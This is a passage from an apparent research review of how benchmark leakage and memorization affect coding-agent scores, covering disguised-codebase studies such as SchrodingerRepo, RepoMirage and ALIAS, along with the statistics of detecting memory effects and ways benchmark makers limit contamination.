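The disguise leaves the names of outside libraries visible, and Django's imports of two small ones, `asgiref` and `sqlparse`, are a strong hint to anyone who knows them. An agent that suspected it was working on Django might also be able to check by searching for `QuerySet`. From Chen and colleagues' description, the translator would apparently pass that name through unchanged, so the search would find matches in the real files. They don't report whether any agent tried this.

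Levels 3 and 4 do alter the files, so Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests on each new version. To guard against new faults, they kept a version only if the tests that should already pass still passed. They also required the tests for the bug to still fail, to check that the rewriting hadn't fixed it by accident. Human reviewers examined 100 randomly chosen tasks for each level and confirmed that the original and disguised versions posed the same problem with equivalent information.

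### Results by level

Chen and colleagues ran the agents in mini-swe-agent, a simple command-line scaffold, and limited them to 250 actions per task. They made three disguised versions of every task at each level and averaged the results. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved, with the average number of actions in brackets.

| Change | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
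|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% (20) | 46.8% (11) | 72.8% (46) |
| Level 1: reworded issue | 44.6% (20) | 46.8% (12) | 70.8% (62) |
| Level 2: new names | 37.2% (33) | 40.4% (15) | 66.8% (98) |
| Level 3: new order | 43.0% (22) | 43.4% (13) | 72.0% (48) |
| Level 4: rewritten code | 43.4% (22) | 44.6% (13) | 70.0% (49) |
| All four | 36.2% (33) | 35.6% (20) | 66.8% (100) |

Rewording the issue did not change the success rates of the two GPT models. It lowered DeepSeek's by 2.0 points, which is not statistically significant, although DeepSeek also took a third more actions. Changing the names lowered success rates by 7.4, 6.4 and 6.0 points across the three models, and making all four changes together lowered them by 8.4, 11.2 and 6.0 points.

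Chen and colleagues conclude that models rely on familiar features at several levels, not only on names. GPT-5.4-mini's results support this, since it lost 4.8 points more with all four changes than with new names alone. But GPT 5.1 lost only 1.0 point more, and DeepSeek lost no additional points. For those two models, new names account for nearly all of the combined effect.

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell the most, by 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%. However, Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage in their recall experiment. If memory was helping, hiding the project should hurt most on these tasks, so the figure isn't comparable with the others. If they had also run Gemini on the remaining 200 tasks, a smaller fall there would have been useful evidence that leakage made the difference.

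### Where the extra effort went

With all four changes applied, the agents spent most of their extra actions exploring the code. Moving between folders, searching, reading and running small experiments made up 81.6% of the additional actions for GPT-5.4-mini and 83.6% for DeepSeek. Editing and testing made up the rest. Each model also had to process about three and a half times as much text as it did originally.

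One Django task shows how this happens. Django can generate a method called `get_FOO_display()`, where `FOO` stands for the name of a field, and a user complains that it overwrites their own method of the same name. On the original code, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in Django's `db/models` folder, found the line that installs the method, and finished in 37 actions.

In the disguised code, the method was called `render_%s_label` and the folder `storage_engine/object_models`. The agent listed the files, searched the code and tests for anything related to display, and studied how Django registers fields. After finding the right line, it read more files and built a small reproduction of the bug to make sure. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions.

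That run came fairly close to the limit of 250 actions, which suggests that some agents may have failed because they ran out of actions, not because they couldn't find a fix. This could matter most for DeepSeek, which averaged 100 actions on the disguised tasks. Chen and colleagues don't say how many runs reached the limit. They argue that DeepSeek's score fell less than GPT-5.4-mini's because DeepSeek explored more. GPT-5.4-mini also solved fewer of the disguised tasks.

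### Newer tasks and questions about code

The disguise might make tasks harder even for an agent with no memory of the project. To check, Chen and colleagues used 110 tasks from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark. They tested only GPT-5.4-mini, which is older than all of these tasks. Its success rate was 17.27% both with and without the disguise.

The model also needed only 8% more actions on the disguised versions of the newer tasks, compared with 76% more on SWE-bench Verified. This fits the idea that the disguise mainly removes a familiarity that the model doesn't have with newer tasks. But the newer tasks were also much harder, and the model already explored more on their original versions (16 actions per task, compared with 11 on SWE-bench Verified).

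A success rate of 17.27% is 19 of the 110 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same proportion here would be four or five tasks, a drop that ordinary variation between runs could hide. The control therefore makes it unlikely that the disguise made tasks much harder in general, but it doesn't show how much of the original fall came from the model no longer being able to use what it had memorized.

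Chen and colleagues also used SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about codebases, with 144 questions on the Python projects Conan, Reflex and Streamlink. With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71, and DeepSeek's from 72.97 to 72.42. New names again had the largest effect, and rewording the question had almost none. DeepSeek's score barely changed, but it took 43% more actions, so reporting only scores would leave out most of the effect on DeepSeek.

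### When rewording removes information

Some other studies have found that rewriting an issue lowers scores considerably. *Saving SWE-Bench* (October 2025), for instance, rewrote benchmark issues to resemble the requests developers type to coding assistants. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) point out that such rewriting changes several things at once, because real requests are more casual and much less informative than GitHub issues.

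Kim and colleagues separated the effect of writing style from the effect of missing information. They took 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and sorted each issue's sentences by the kind of information they contain, such as the fault, the behaviour the user wanted, or the steps to reproduce the problem. GPT-5.4 rewrote the text in a casual style but kept technical details such as error messages and file paths. This let them change the style while keeping all the information, or remove one kind of information at a time.

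Changing the style alone had little effect on the four models tested this way. On average, scores did not change for bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points for feature requests, and no individual result was statistically significant. This agrees with the Level 1 results in SchrodingerRepo, where a checker restores any requirement that the rewording drops.

Removing information did lower scores. Kim and colleagues found that 88% of real requests state only the problem, sometimes with a few incidental details, compared with 7% of benchmark issues. When they cut the benchmark issues down to match, success fell by an average of 6.4 points across seven models. For bug fixes, the most important information was the behaviour the user wanted. Removing it lowered success by an average of 8.0 points, whereas removing the reproduction steps, software versions and other details together lowered it by only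 1.8.

In an invented example, an agent that reads "Exporting an empty table crashes" can't tell whether the program should write an empty file or show a clear error message, but the hidden tests accept only one.

The studies are therefore consistent, since rewording lowers scores only when it loses requirements. Losing one important kind of information lowered scores about as much as renaming a whole codebase did in SchrodingerRepo, although the models were different. A benchmark maker who paraphrases a project description carelessly could easily mistake the drop caused by missing information for the effect of hiding the project.

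### Other changes to the code

Renaming can also affect models that don't have to search for anything. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, gave seven models one faulty Java function at a time, with its documentation, a failing test and the resulting error. They replaced variable and parameter names with synonyms or abbreviations and made small changes to structure and formatting, using only changes that people had rated as natural.

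On Defects4J, a well-known collection of 854 older bugs, success fell by anywhere from 4.1% for GPT-4o to 15.98% for Llama 3.1. The falls were smaller on GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from 2023 and were less likely to have been seen by the models. The models were given the faulty function, so trouble finding the right file can't explain these results. However, the headline figures combine new names with other changes, so they don't measure the effect of renaming alone.

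Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, kept the names of files, classes and functions but made many small changes inside the code. They swapped the two branches of a condition, renamed local variables, split strings in two, and inserted code that never runs. They tested four models in two scaffolds on 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Each agent attempted the original version of a task 20 times and each of 20 altered versions once, so the study's average scores are less affected by chance than those of most such studies.

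Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, but only six of the drops were statistically significant. The largest drop was 6.7 points. With mini-swe-agent, the average drop was 1.25 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.88 on SWE-Bench Pro, roughly similar to Levels 3 and 4 of SchrodingerRepo.

Scores fell more on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified in both scaffolds, even though OpenAI found more leakage on Verified. If lost memory were the main cause, the falls should have been larger on Verified. Some of the changes also made the code more confusing for any reader. For example, the researchers planted unused text containing words from the issue, which misled Claude Opus 4.5 when it searched for one of those words.

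The size of the drop also depended on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with mini-swe-agent and 5.2 with OpenCode. SchrodingerRepo's results all come from mini-swe-agent, so its drops might well be larger or smaller with another scaffold.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMirage*, found much larger effects. They made three changes to the codebases in SWE-bench Verified:

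- They renamed the file that needs fixing, put a folder with its old name in its place, and added decoy files that closely resemble it.
- They routed each import through a chain of four intermediate files.
- They moved fixed values out of the code and into separate data files.

The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.2% to 63.2%, and GPT-4.1 from 38.4% to 18.2%.

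Li and colleagues designed these changes to make agents combine information from more files. Decoys and four-step imports would also slow a programmer who had never seen the project, so the 17-point fall can't be used to estimate how much familiarity helps. Their results on the original tasks are more relevant to leakage. GPT-5 inspected only one file in more than half of the tasks it solved. The issue may have made the location obvious, or GPT-5 may have already known the project, and hiding the names would remove much of the advantage of that knowledge.

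### Writing from a description alone

All of these studies give the model existing code. The closest experiment to rebuilding software from a brief is *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), which gave models an English description of a system and asked for a specification in TLA+. Engineers use this language to describe how a system may behave before they build it, and a program called TLC checks the specification by exploring every state that a small version of the system can reach. The models did not receive the human-written specification, which came from a public GitHub repository.

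The researchers replaced the names chosen by the original author with random ones in 111 tasks and confirmed that the renamed originals still passed TLC. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 28.3% to 18.2%, and GPT-5's fell from 9.2% to 7.0%.

Most of this drop came from a fault in the grading. One task describes a barrier, where processes wait for each other before continuing. The checker looks for properties called `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty`, which the description doesn't mention. A model has a fair chance of guessing `TypeOK`, because many TLA+ authors use it. After the renaming, the checker looked for `Octvcq` and `Bvwcdylhaazalut`, which no model could guess. In 78 of the 111 tasks, the description left out at least one required name, and Claude's success on those fell from 11.3% to zero.

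Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same answers by comparing how the specifications behave, regardless of the names they use. On the 90 tasks where this was possible, Claude's score fell from 38.4% to 35.3%, and GPT-5's stayed at 10.9%. Claude's 3.1-point drop could be due to chance, since the true effect could be anything from a small gain to a loss of about seven points.

They also measured how much new names lower the success of a model that has no memory of the task. They trained two copies each of two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma 4 31B, one on each half of the tasks, and tested each copy on the half it hadn't seen. When solutions were graded by behaviour, new names lowered success on unseen tasks by 4.9 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma, although Gemma's drop could be due to chance. Choosing meaningful new names instead of random strings may not reduce the drop. Under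 the original, name-based grading, Claude and GPT-5 did equally well with both kinds of names to within 5 points, so meaningful names could still help slightly.

A rebuild-from-scratch benchmark could have the same fault if its brief omits a name that the hidden tests require. An agent might guess the original name from convention or memory, but it can't guess an invented replacement. Zero2Repo's interface contract and RepoCraft's flexible grader should largely prevent this.

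### From fixing issues to rebuilding projects

Level 1's lack of effect is weak evidence about whether RepoCraft's paraphrasing works. An agent fixing a reworded Django issue still has the whole Django codebase, so the wording is a minor cue, whereas the brief is almost the only cue in a rebuild-from-scratch task. Changing "scikit-learn" to "MLKit-Py" could therefore matter much more than rewording an issue, provided that the rest of the brief doesn't identify the project.

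The score drops from namespace remapping don't carry over directly to tasks that start from an empty workspace either. Much of the benefit of knowing Django in an issue-fixing task is knowing where to look, and an agent in an empty workspace has no existing code to search. It can still draw on memory for a list of features to include, a workable design, and the code itself. SchrodingerRepo doesn't measure any of these separately.

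The amount of detail in the brief also affects scores. *Skeleton Coding* reports that agents passed more tests when the specification covered more of the library's structure. A vaguer brief could therefore lower every agent's scores, as the shortened issues did in RealSWE.

ALIAS avoids the problem of visible code, but its specifications are much shorter than a library and much rarer in training data. The benchmark it draws on found only 1,614 candidate specifications across 13 public repositories. Its descriptions also kept 91% of the ordinary words behind the changed names, such as "barrier" and "process", so a model could still recognise a system from its subject. A small effect here doesn't rule out a larger one for pandas or Django, which models have seen far more often and which contain far more to memorise.

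## Does a fall in scores show that a model was relying on memory?

A fall in scores after renaming doesn't by itself show that a model was relying on memory, because new names can make a task harder even for a model that has never seen the project. To separate the two effects, researchers have to measure how much the same kind of renaming lowers scores on projects the model hasn't seen, and few have done so.

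### Rival explanations

If an agent solves fewer Django tasks after software renames `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite` throughout the codebase, it may have lost a memory cue. The agent associated `QuerySet` with a particular file and behavior, and it has no such associations with `LedgerSuite`.

But `QuerySet` is also a descriptive name. Even a programmer who has never used Django can guess that it has to do with the results of a database query. Good names help document the code, so losing them would slow down a new employee as well as a model.

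The new name may also mislead an agent. "Ledger" suggests accounting, so an agent looking for database code might skip a file with that name. Random strings avoid this problem, but they are hard to tell apart and usually take more tokens to read and write.

The renaming software can also lower scores by adding errors and extra work. For example, one wrong substitution by SchrodingerRepo's translator could make a search return nothing. Grading can cause a fall too, as in ALIAS, where the checker looked for names that the task description never mentioned.

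### Changing only the names

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in two sets of Python programs, ClassEval and LiveCodeBench, and changed nothing else. ClassEval consists of classes with descriptive names, while LiveCodeBench consists of solutions to competition puzzles, where a typical variable name is two characters long.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to summarise a class called `MinesweeperGame`, it correctly described the game. Without the names, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper. Its average score for class summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7, but its score for the puzzles fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. This is what we would expect if the names had been supplying meaning, since the puzzles had little meaning in their names to lose. (ClassEval is public, so memory may have contributed.)

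They also asked models to predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on its names at all. Accuracy still fell in most cases. To find out whether memory was involved, they changed the inputs so that the correct output changed, and counted how often a model gave the output for the *old* input. These are the results for two models on the competition puzzles:

| Names in the code | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o old outputs | Llama 4 Maverick accuracy | Llama 4 Maverick old outputs |
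|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 13 | 80.2% | 9 |
| Strings that look alike | 68.7% | 5 | 56.4% | 5 |
| Misleading names | 82.3% | 2 | 75.5% | 3 |

The old outputs are good evidence of memory because they appear nowhere in the prompt and the researchers excluded programs with only a few possible outputs. The old outputs became much rarer after renaming, so the original names probably acted as cues.

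However, the larger fall in accuracy came from the renaming that disrupted memory less. Misleading names removed most of the old outputs but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.6 points. Look-alike strings left more of the old outputs in place but lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, probably mostly because the variables were hard to tell apart.

The same reasoning applies whenever two renaming schemes both hide the original names but affect scores differently. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, found that every search model did worse with neutral names and worse still with random ones. Losing the original names can't easily explain the second drop, because the neutral names had already replaced them.

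The drop in accuracy also varies by model. The scheme most like SchrodingerRepo's replaces names with terms from another field, such as medicine. On the competition puzzles, it lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by 0.7 points and Llama 4 Maverick's by 16.3.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compares small open models with 50 computer science students who had worked through the same 20 short functions in an earlier study. Uninformative names changed the accuracy of the two best models by a point or less, but misleading names lowered it by 12.0 and 10.8 points. The students' accuracy was 40.5% with the original names, 38.7% with uninformative ones and 38.0% with misleading ones. The functions came from a public benchmark, so the models may have seen them, but being unable to rely on memory would not explain why misleading names lowered the models' accuracy so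 much more than uninformative ones.

Removing names can correct some errors. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), models had to recognise which algorithm a piece of code implements. With random names, they found 4–5 percentage points fewer of the correct implementations, but a larger share of the matches they reported were right. This may be because they no longer saw method names like `sort`, which could have led them to report the wrong sorting algorithm.

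### Do familiar tasks fall further?

If lost memory causes the fall, scores should drop most on the code that a model knows best. De Koning and colleagues tested this in their study of Java bugs. They measured familiarity by the probability *p* that a model assigns to each token of the original code, given the tokens before it:

negative log-likelihood = −log *p*

A token with a probability of 90% scores about 0.1 and one with 1% scores about 4.6, so a low average means the code is familiar to the model. Success fell more where the original code was more familiar, and the correlation was strong.

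This is better evidence of memory than a fall alone. But a model can also find code predictable because it is conventional, even if the model has never seen that particular code. Conventional code tends to have conventional names, which may be the most useful to a reader, so removing them could cause a larger fall in scores even without memory.

In ALIAS, Bisharat and colleagues showed models the first 40% of a published specification, along with its repository and path, and asked them to continue it. The amount of the real file a model could reproduce didn't predict which tasks it would fail after renaming. But most of the score drops in that study came from grading, so this result is only weak evidence about renaming in general.

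### When memory gets in the way

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked models to convert a program from version 1 to version 2 of Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The models received a description of the task but no files or tools, and they usually passed the same 53 of 79 tests. When the researchers renamed everything in the library, nearly all attempts passed the same 24.

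Memory clearly mattered here. On four invented libraries, models working under the same conditions met none of the requirements in 154 attempts. When the prompt included the rules and source files, they met at least nine of the 12 requirements in 299 of 300 attempts.

However, the drop of 29 tests isn't a clean measure of lost memory. A model could recall every rule of Pydantic and still fail tests, because the prompt didn't include the new names.

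Another experiment renamed only part of the library. The models used both the old and new forms of 8% of the changed names when five were changed, and 35% when ten were changed. A model that had never seen Pydantic would have no old names to mix in. So a familiar project's score can fall partly because memory causes mistakes, and researchers who attribute the whole fall to losing the help of memory will overestimate how much memory helped.

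### Same behaviour, harder task

Benchmark makers usually check a disguised codebase by running its tests. Passing tests show that the code still behaves the same way, but not that it is equally easy to repair. In RepoMirage, for example, Li and colleagues added decoy files, indirect imports and separate data files. They confirmed that the programs still worked as before, but the average success rate fell by 17 points. Each change lowered scores when used alone.

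The size of the fall is also weak evidence of which model remembers more. Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved similar shares of the original tasks (69.2% and 67.8%), but Qwen3-Coder-Next lost 26.6 points and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost 14.4. Qwen3-Coder-Next may have lost more because it is worse at handling an awkward codebase. After the changes, it opened an average of 27 files per task, compared with 12 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

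Li and colleagues found that agents often kept exploring when they should have started editing. Scores rose when the agent first summarised the relevant structure. But this improvement doesn't identify the cause either, because a summary would also help an agent that used to remember the layout and no longer recognised it.

### Subtracting the difficulty

Researchers can estimate the cost of the new names by applying the same renaming to projects that the model has never seen, and then subtracting:

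memory effect = (fall on familiar projects) − (fall on unseen projects)

Both falls in scores include the difficulty added by renaming, but only the first also includes the effect of lost memory. Subtracting the second fall from the first isolates that effect if the renaming adds the same difficulty to both groups.

Bisharat and colleagues could make this comparison unusually well because they controlled what their models had seen. They trained two copies of each model so that each task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. For Qwen, this training raised success by 7.6 points under the original names and 4.2 under the new ones. The memory effect is the difference between these gains, which was 3.3 points when calculated before rounding (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 7.3). For Gemma, it was 3.6 points (−0.9 to 8.2).

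Qwen lost about 8.2 points on the tasks in its training half, but a drop of 4.9 points also appeared on unseen tasks, so more than half of the fall was not due to lost memory. The study is small, and brief extra training may leave weaker memories than pretraining does, so the proportions could be quite different for Django.

The same calculation for GPT-5.4-mini, using SchrodingerRepo's success rates on SWE-bench Verified and on the newer tasks, gives

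(46.8 − 35.6) − (17.27 − 17.27) = 11.2 points

Taken at face value, this means that scores fell entirely because the model could no longer rely on memory. Chen and colleagues conclude much the same, saying that paraphrasing doesn't make the tasks harder to solve.

### Could the control have detected a fall?

The calculation assumes that added difficulty would lower scores by the same number of points on both sets. But GPT-5.4-mini solved far fewer of the newer tasks to begin with, so the same *proportional* fall there would be only 4.1 points, or four to five tasks.

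A fall of that size could easily escape notice. Suppose the disguise made the model fail five tasks it had solved before, and the model gained none in return. If the disguise had no real effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all five going in the same direction would be

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%

This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the fall would not be statistically significant even if every task that changed did so in the same direction. In practice, some tasks would change in the other direction, which would make the fall even harder to detect.

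If the disguise really did lower scores on the newer tasks by 4.1 points, the memory effect would be 7.1 points instead of 11.2. The uncertainty is wider than the gap between those two estimates. If the disguise changes the outcome, for better or worse, of 20% of the older tasks and 10% of the newer ones, the 95% interval around 11.2 would run from roughly 4 to 18 points. Some memory effect seems likely on these figures, but its size is very uncertain.

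Memory may affect the control too. The newer issues appeared after the model's release, but Chen and colleagues mention that the agent's extra effort was greater in widely used, long-standing repositories, some of which the model had probably seen. In that case, the subtraction removes part of the effect of knowing a project along with the added difficulty, and the remaining difference mostly reflects memory of particular tasks.

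After paraphrasing, the agent processed 255% more text on SWE-bench Verified but only 22% more on the newer tasks. This difference is somewhat stronger evidence of memory than the fall in scores, because it doesn't depend on how many tasks the model could originally solve.

### When an unchanged score hides memory

Likewise, an unchanged score does not show that the model had no memory of the project. The model may still recognise the project from the rest of the brief, or recall its code without recognising the project.

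Bisharat and colleagues measured this directly, using the probability each trained model assigned to the human-written specification. Training on a task raised the average log-likelihood per token by 0.34, which makes a typical token about 40% more likely. After renaming, the gain was still 0.18. For keywords, operators and other tokens that don't overlap a changed name, it fell only from 0.31 to 0.24, so renaming left about three-quarters of the model's memory of the structure intact. A model could likewise retain the logic of a scikit-learn algorithm after the names that go with it are removed.

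A new name can also hide the project while making its purpose clearer, and these two effects can cancel out. "TableKit", for example, is more descriptive than "pandas". If a model lost 3 points because the project was hidden and gained 3 because its purpose was clearer, its score wouldn't change. RepoCraft's descriptions already state each project's purpose, so any such gain is probably small, but nobody has measured it.

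An unchanged score may also come from a study too small to detect a change. *The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026), which examines how to choose code for a model to read, handles this well by calling such results inconclusive and reporting the smallest effect it would have been likely to detect.

### Why 1,052 tasks are not 1,052 observations

RepoCraft's 1,052 tasks check only six libraries per agent. If an agent gets MLKit-Py's data storage wrong, dozens of that library's 236 tasks may fail for that one reason.

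Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, which measures how much less information related observations provide. If each project has *m* tasks, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same project, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

RepoCraft has an average of about 175.3 tasks per project. No one has published its ρ, but even a modest value of 0.05 gives

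1 + (175.3 − 1) × 0.05 ≈ 9.7

and 1,052 ÷ 9.7 is roughly 108 effective tasks. For a pass rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error would grow from about 3 points to more than 9. If ρ were 0.2, only about 29 effective tasks would remain.

Adding more tasks from the same projects hardly helps, because with six projects and a ρ of 0.05, the effective number of tasks can never exceed 6 ÷ 0.05, or 120. Adding new projects helps much more. Twenty projects with 50 tasks each would have slightly fewer tasks in total than RepoCraft, but an effective number of about 290.

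Running the same projects under both names reduces the problem, because each project is compared with itself and it no longer matters that sympy is harder than requests. The problem remains to the extent that the change in score is similar for tasks from the same project. It probably is similar, since a model may have memorized much of pandas and only a little of statsmodels.

SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 repositories, has a milder form of the same problem. In one comparison by Adkins and Trapaidze, changing how they selected the code raised a model's success rate from 39.2% to 46.8%. If all 500 tasks were independent, the 95% interval for this 7.6-point gain would be about 3.6 to 11.6 points. When they allowed for tasks from the same repository being related, the interval was 0.8 to 13.1. Another gain, of 5.7 points, looked significant when tasks were treated as independent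 (*p* = 0.0097), but its adjusted interval included zero. Adkins and Trapaidze describe the adjusted intervals as approximate because 12 repositories are few for this kind of adjustment.

### The experiment RepoCraft would need

Measuring the effect of RepoCraft's paraphrasing would require four sets of runs, with familiar and unseen projects each tested under real and paraphrased names. The model, framework, tests and time limit would stay the same, and agents would have no web access. Both briefs for each project would state the same requirements.

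The unseen projects could be private code or projects released after the model's training cutoff. They should resemble the familiar ones in subject, size and level of detail in the brief. They should also be about as easy for the model to build, because in SchrodingerRepo's control the model's scores started low and had little room to fall.

A further test condition would help explain any fall. The brief would keep the name "MLKit-Py" but say that it is a renamed version of scikit-learn. If the score recovered, the missing cue to the project's identity probably caused the fall. If the score stayed low, the new wording itself would be a more likely cause.

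Scores could also fall because the grader misses good code. Given the project's real name, an agent might call a function `mean_pinball_loss`, as scikit-learn does, and RepoCraft's grader would find it easily. Given the paraphrased name, the agent might write an equally good function called `quantile_error`, which the grader could miss in all three of its attempts. People who don't know which brief the agent received should therefore check a sample of the functions that the grader reports as missing.

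Each build also needs to be run more than once, because an agent's results vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, and each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, a setting that in theory makes a model choose the same words every time. On one Django task, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". Only the second run solved the task. A paraphrased brief changes the model's input from the start, so it can easily change individual results by chance.

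If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect, the number of runs needed for each of two conditions is about

*n* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ²

If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, it takes nine runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 2-point difference between two falls takes 18 runs per condition, because four averages contribute random error instead of two. RepoCraft's scores may well vary more, since each run produces only six libraries.

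More runs reduce this random variation, but they can't make up for having few projects, so the analysis should calculate one average change per project and compare those averages between the familiar and unseen groups. With 20 projects in each group, two briefs per project and 18 runs per brief, an agent would have to build 1,440 libraries, which would be expensive. A smaller study could look for a 5-point effect with three runs per brief, or 240 builds.

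The researchers should also test whether the model can name the project from each brief. Suppose it can name pandas from both of its briefs but can name statsmodels only from the one with the real name. If scores fall because the model was relying on memory, the score for statsmodels should drop further than the score for pandas. If both drop equally, the wording is the more likely cause.

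## Which other methods limit leakage, and what does each leave open?

Benchmark makers can also choose tasks newer than the model, use private code or little-known projects, discard tasks that a model seems to remember, or stop agents from looking up the original. Most of these methods deal with memorised answers better than renaming does, but few deal with a model's general knowledge of a famous project.

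### Tasks newer than the training cutoff

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live keep adding recent GitHub issues so that testers can score a model only on issues posted after its training cutoff. The model can't have memorised a fix that nobody had written when its training data ended.

Using issues written after a model's training cutoff keeps the exact answers out of its training data, but the model may still know the project. A Django issue from last month still concerns code that is mostly years old. In tests by Liang and colleagues, o3 named a faulty file for 59% of the mostly newer issues from the SWE-bench projects, without seeing any code.

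In *CODE2BENCH*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made project knowledge less useful by testing models on single functions. They took functions from code committed after May 2025, later than the cutoffs of the ten models they tested, and discarded any that depended on the rest of the project. They then generated about 500 inputs for each remaining function and ran the original code to get the right answers. They kept a function only if those inputs exercised every branch of its code.

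The benchmark has 411 Python tasks and 249 Java tasks. The functions average only 14 to 21 lines, so it doesn't test whether an agent can work in a large codebase. Commit dates can also be misleading. Developers often move or copy old functions into new files, so a function committed in June 2025 may have been on GitHub for years.

Tasks must also be newer than the model's training cutoff, not just newer than the copy of the code that the agent receives. *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes snapshots of the projects React and DragonFly and makes tasks from pull requests merged afterwards. This keeps the answers out of any search index built from the snapshot. But the method sets no condition on the model's cutoff, so a model could have been trained on the later pull requests.

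Their results also show that differences in how tasks are described can distort a comparison between old and new tasks. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 which React files a change would affect, and scored its answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and completeness. It averaged 0.23 when the description was little more than the pull request's title, and 0.81 when the description included hints about the fix. If newer issues have shorter descriptions, scores on them will be lower, and it will look as if the model had memorized the older ones.

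Benchmarks that rely on tasks newer than a model's training cutoff also lose usable tasks quickly as newer models come out. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) introduced SWA-Bench, which has 535 tasks from 44 Python applications. Of those tasks, 249 were newer than GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff, but only 44 were newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku's July 2024 cutoff. With 44 tasks, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Adding new tasks solves this problem, but then scores from different editions aren't comparable unless someone reruns the older models.

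Benchmark makers can write new tasks for existing projects instead of waiting for new issues. AI Productivity reports that DeepSWE contains such tasks for 91 repositories in five programming languages. Its prompts are about half as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, but its solutions need 5.5 times as much code. No model can have seen these solutions in training until someone publishes them. However, writing tasks from scratch takes more expert work than collecting pull requests, and a model that knows a project well still has an advantage.

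### Restrictive licences and private code

To keep its code out of training data, SWE-bench Pro takes its public tasks from projects with restrictive licences. These licences typically require anyone who distributes software built on the code to publish their own source. This gives model developers a legal reason to avoid the code, but does not stop them from collecting it.

The licences seem to have helped only partly. OpenAI's February 2026 audit found some recall of SWE-bench Pro, though no model could reproduce a complete gold patch word for word. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview also found signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro, even after Anthropic had filtered benchmark material out of the training data. Models may have failed to recite complete patches partly because the fixes are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified and spread over more files, and a model is much less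 likely to recite 100 lines perfectly than two.

In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after less than five months because it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Software had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by five engineers per task confirmed 249 (34.1%).

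The reason was faulty tasks, not recall, but the two are connected. Some of the faulty tasks are too easy because their tests accept an incomplete fix. Most of the others have tests that require details missing from the description, or descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. These harder tasks make up roughly a quarter of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 76%, but the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model must therefore have passed some of these tasks, by either guessing the missing details or remembering them.

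*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some of these tasks have tests that require the maintainers' exact class names, which favours a model that has memorised the project.

Private code gives much better protection, because model developers can't collect code that was never published and agents can't find it online. SWE-bench Pro includes private code from startups. The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the tasks. OpenAI's audit covered only the public portion of the benchmark. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the code to the company that runs the model, so the benchmark maker has to trust that company not to train on the code.

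OpenAI suggests protecting published benchmark files with a password and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets model developers find the files and remove them from training data. Both precautions protect the benchmark's own files, but neither affects the many copies of Django or pandas already on the internet.

### Little-known projects

A benchmark maker can also choose projects that people rarely copy or discuss, so that less about them appears in a model's training data. Vergopoulos and colleagues built a second benchmark, SWEE-Bench, with 885 tasks from 366 Python projects. The median project has 365 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), compared with about 16,000 in SWE-bench.

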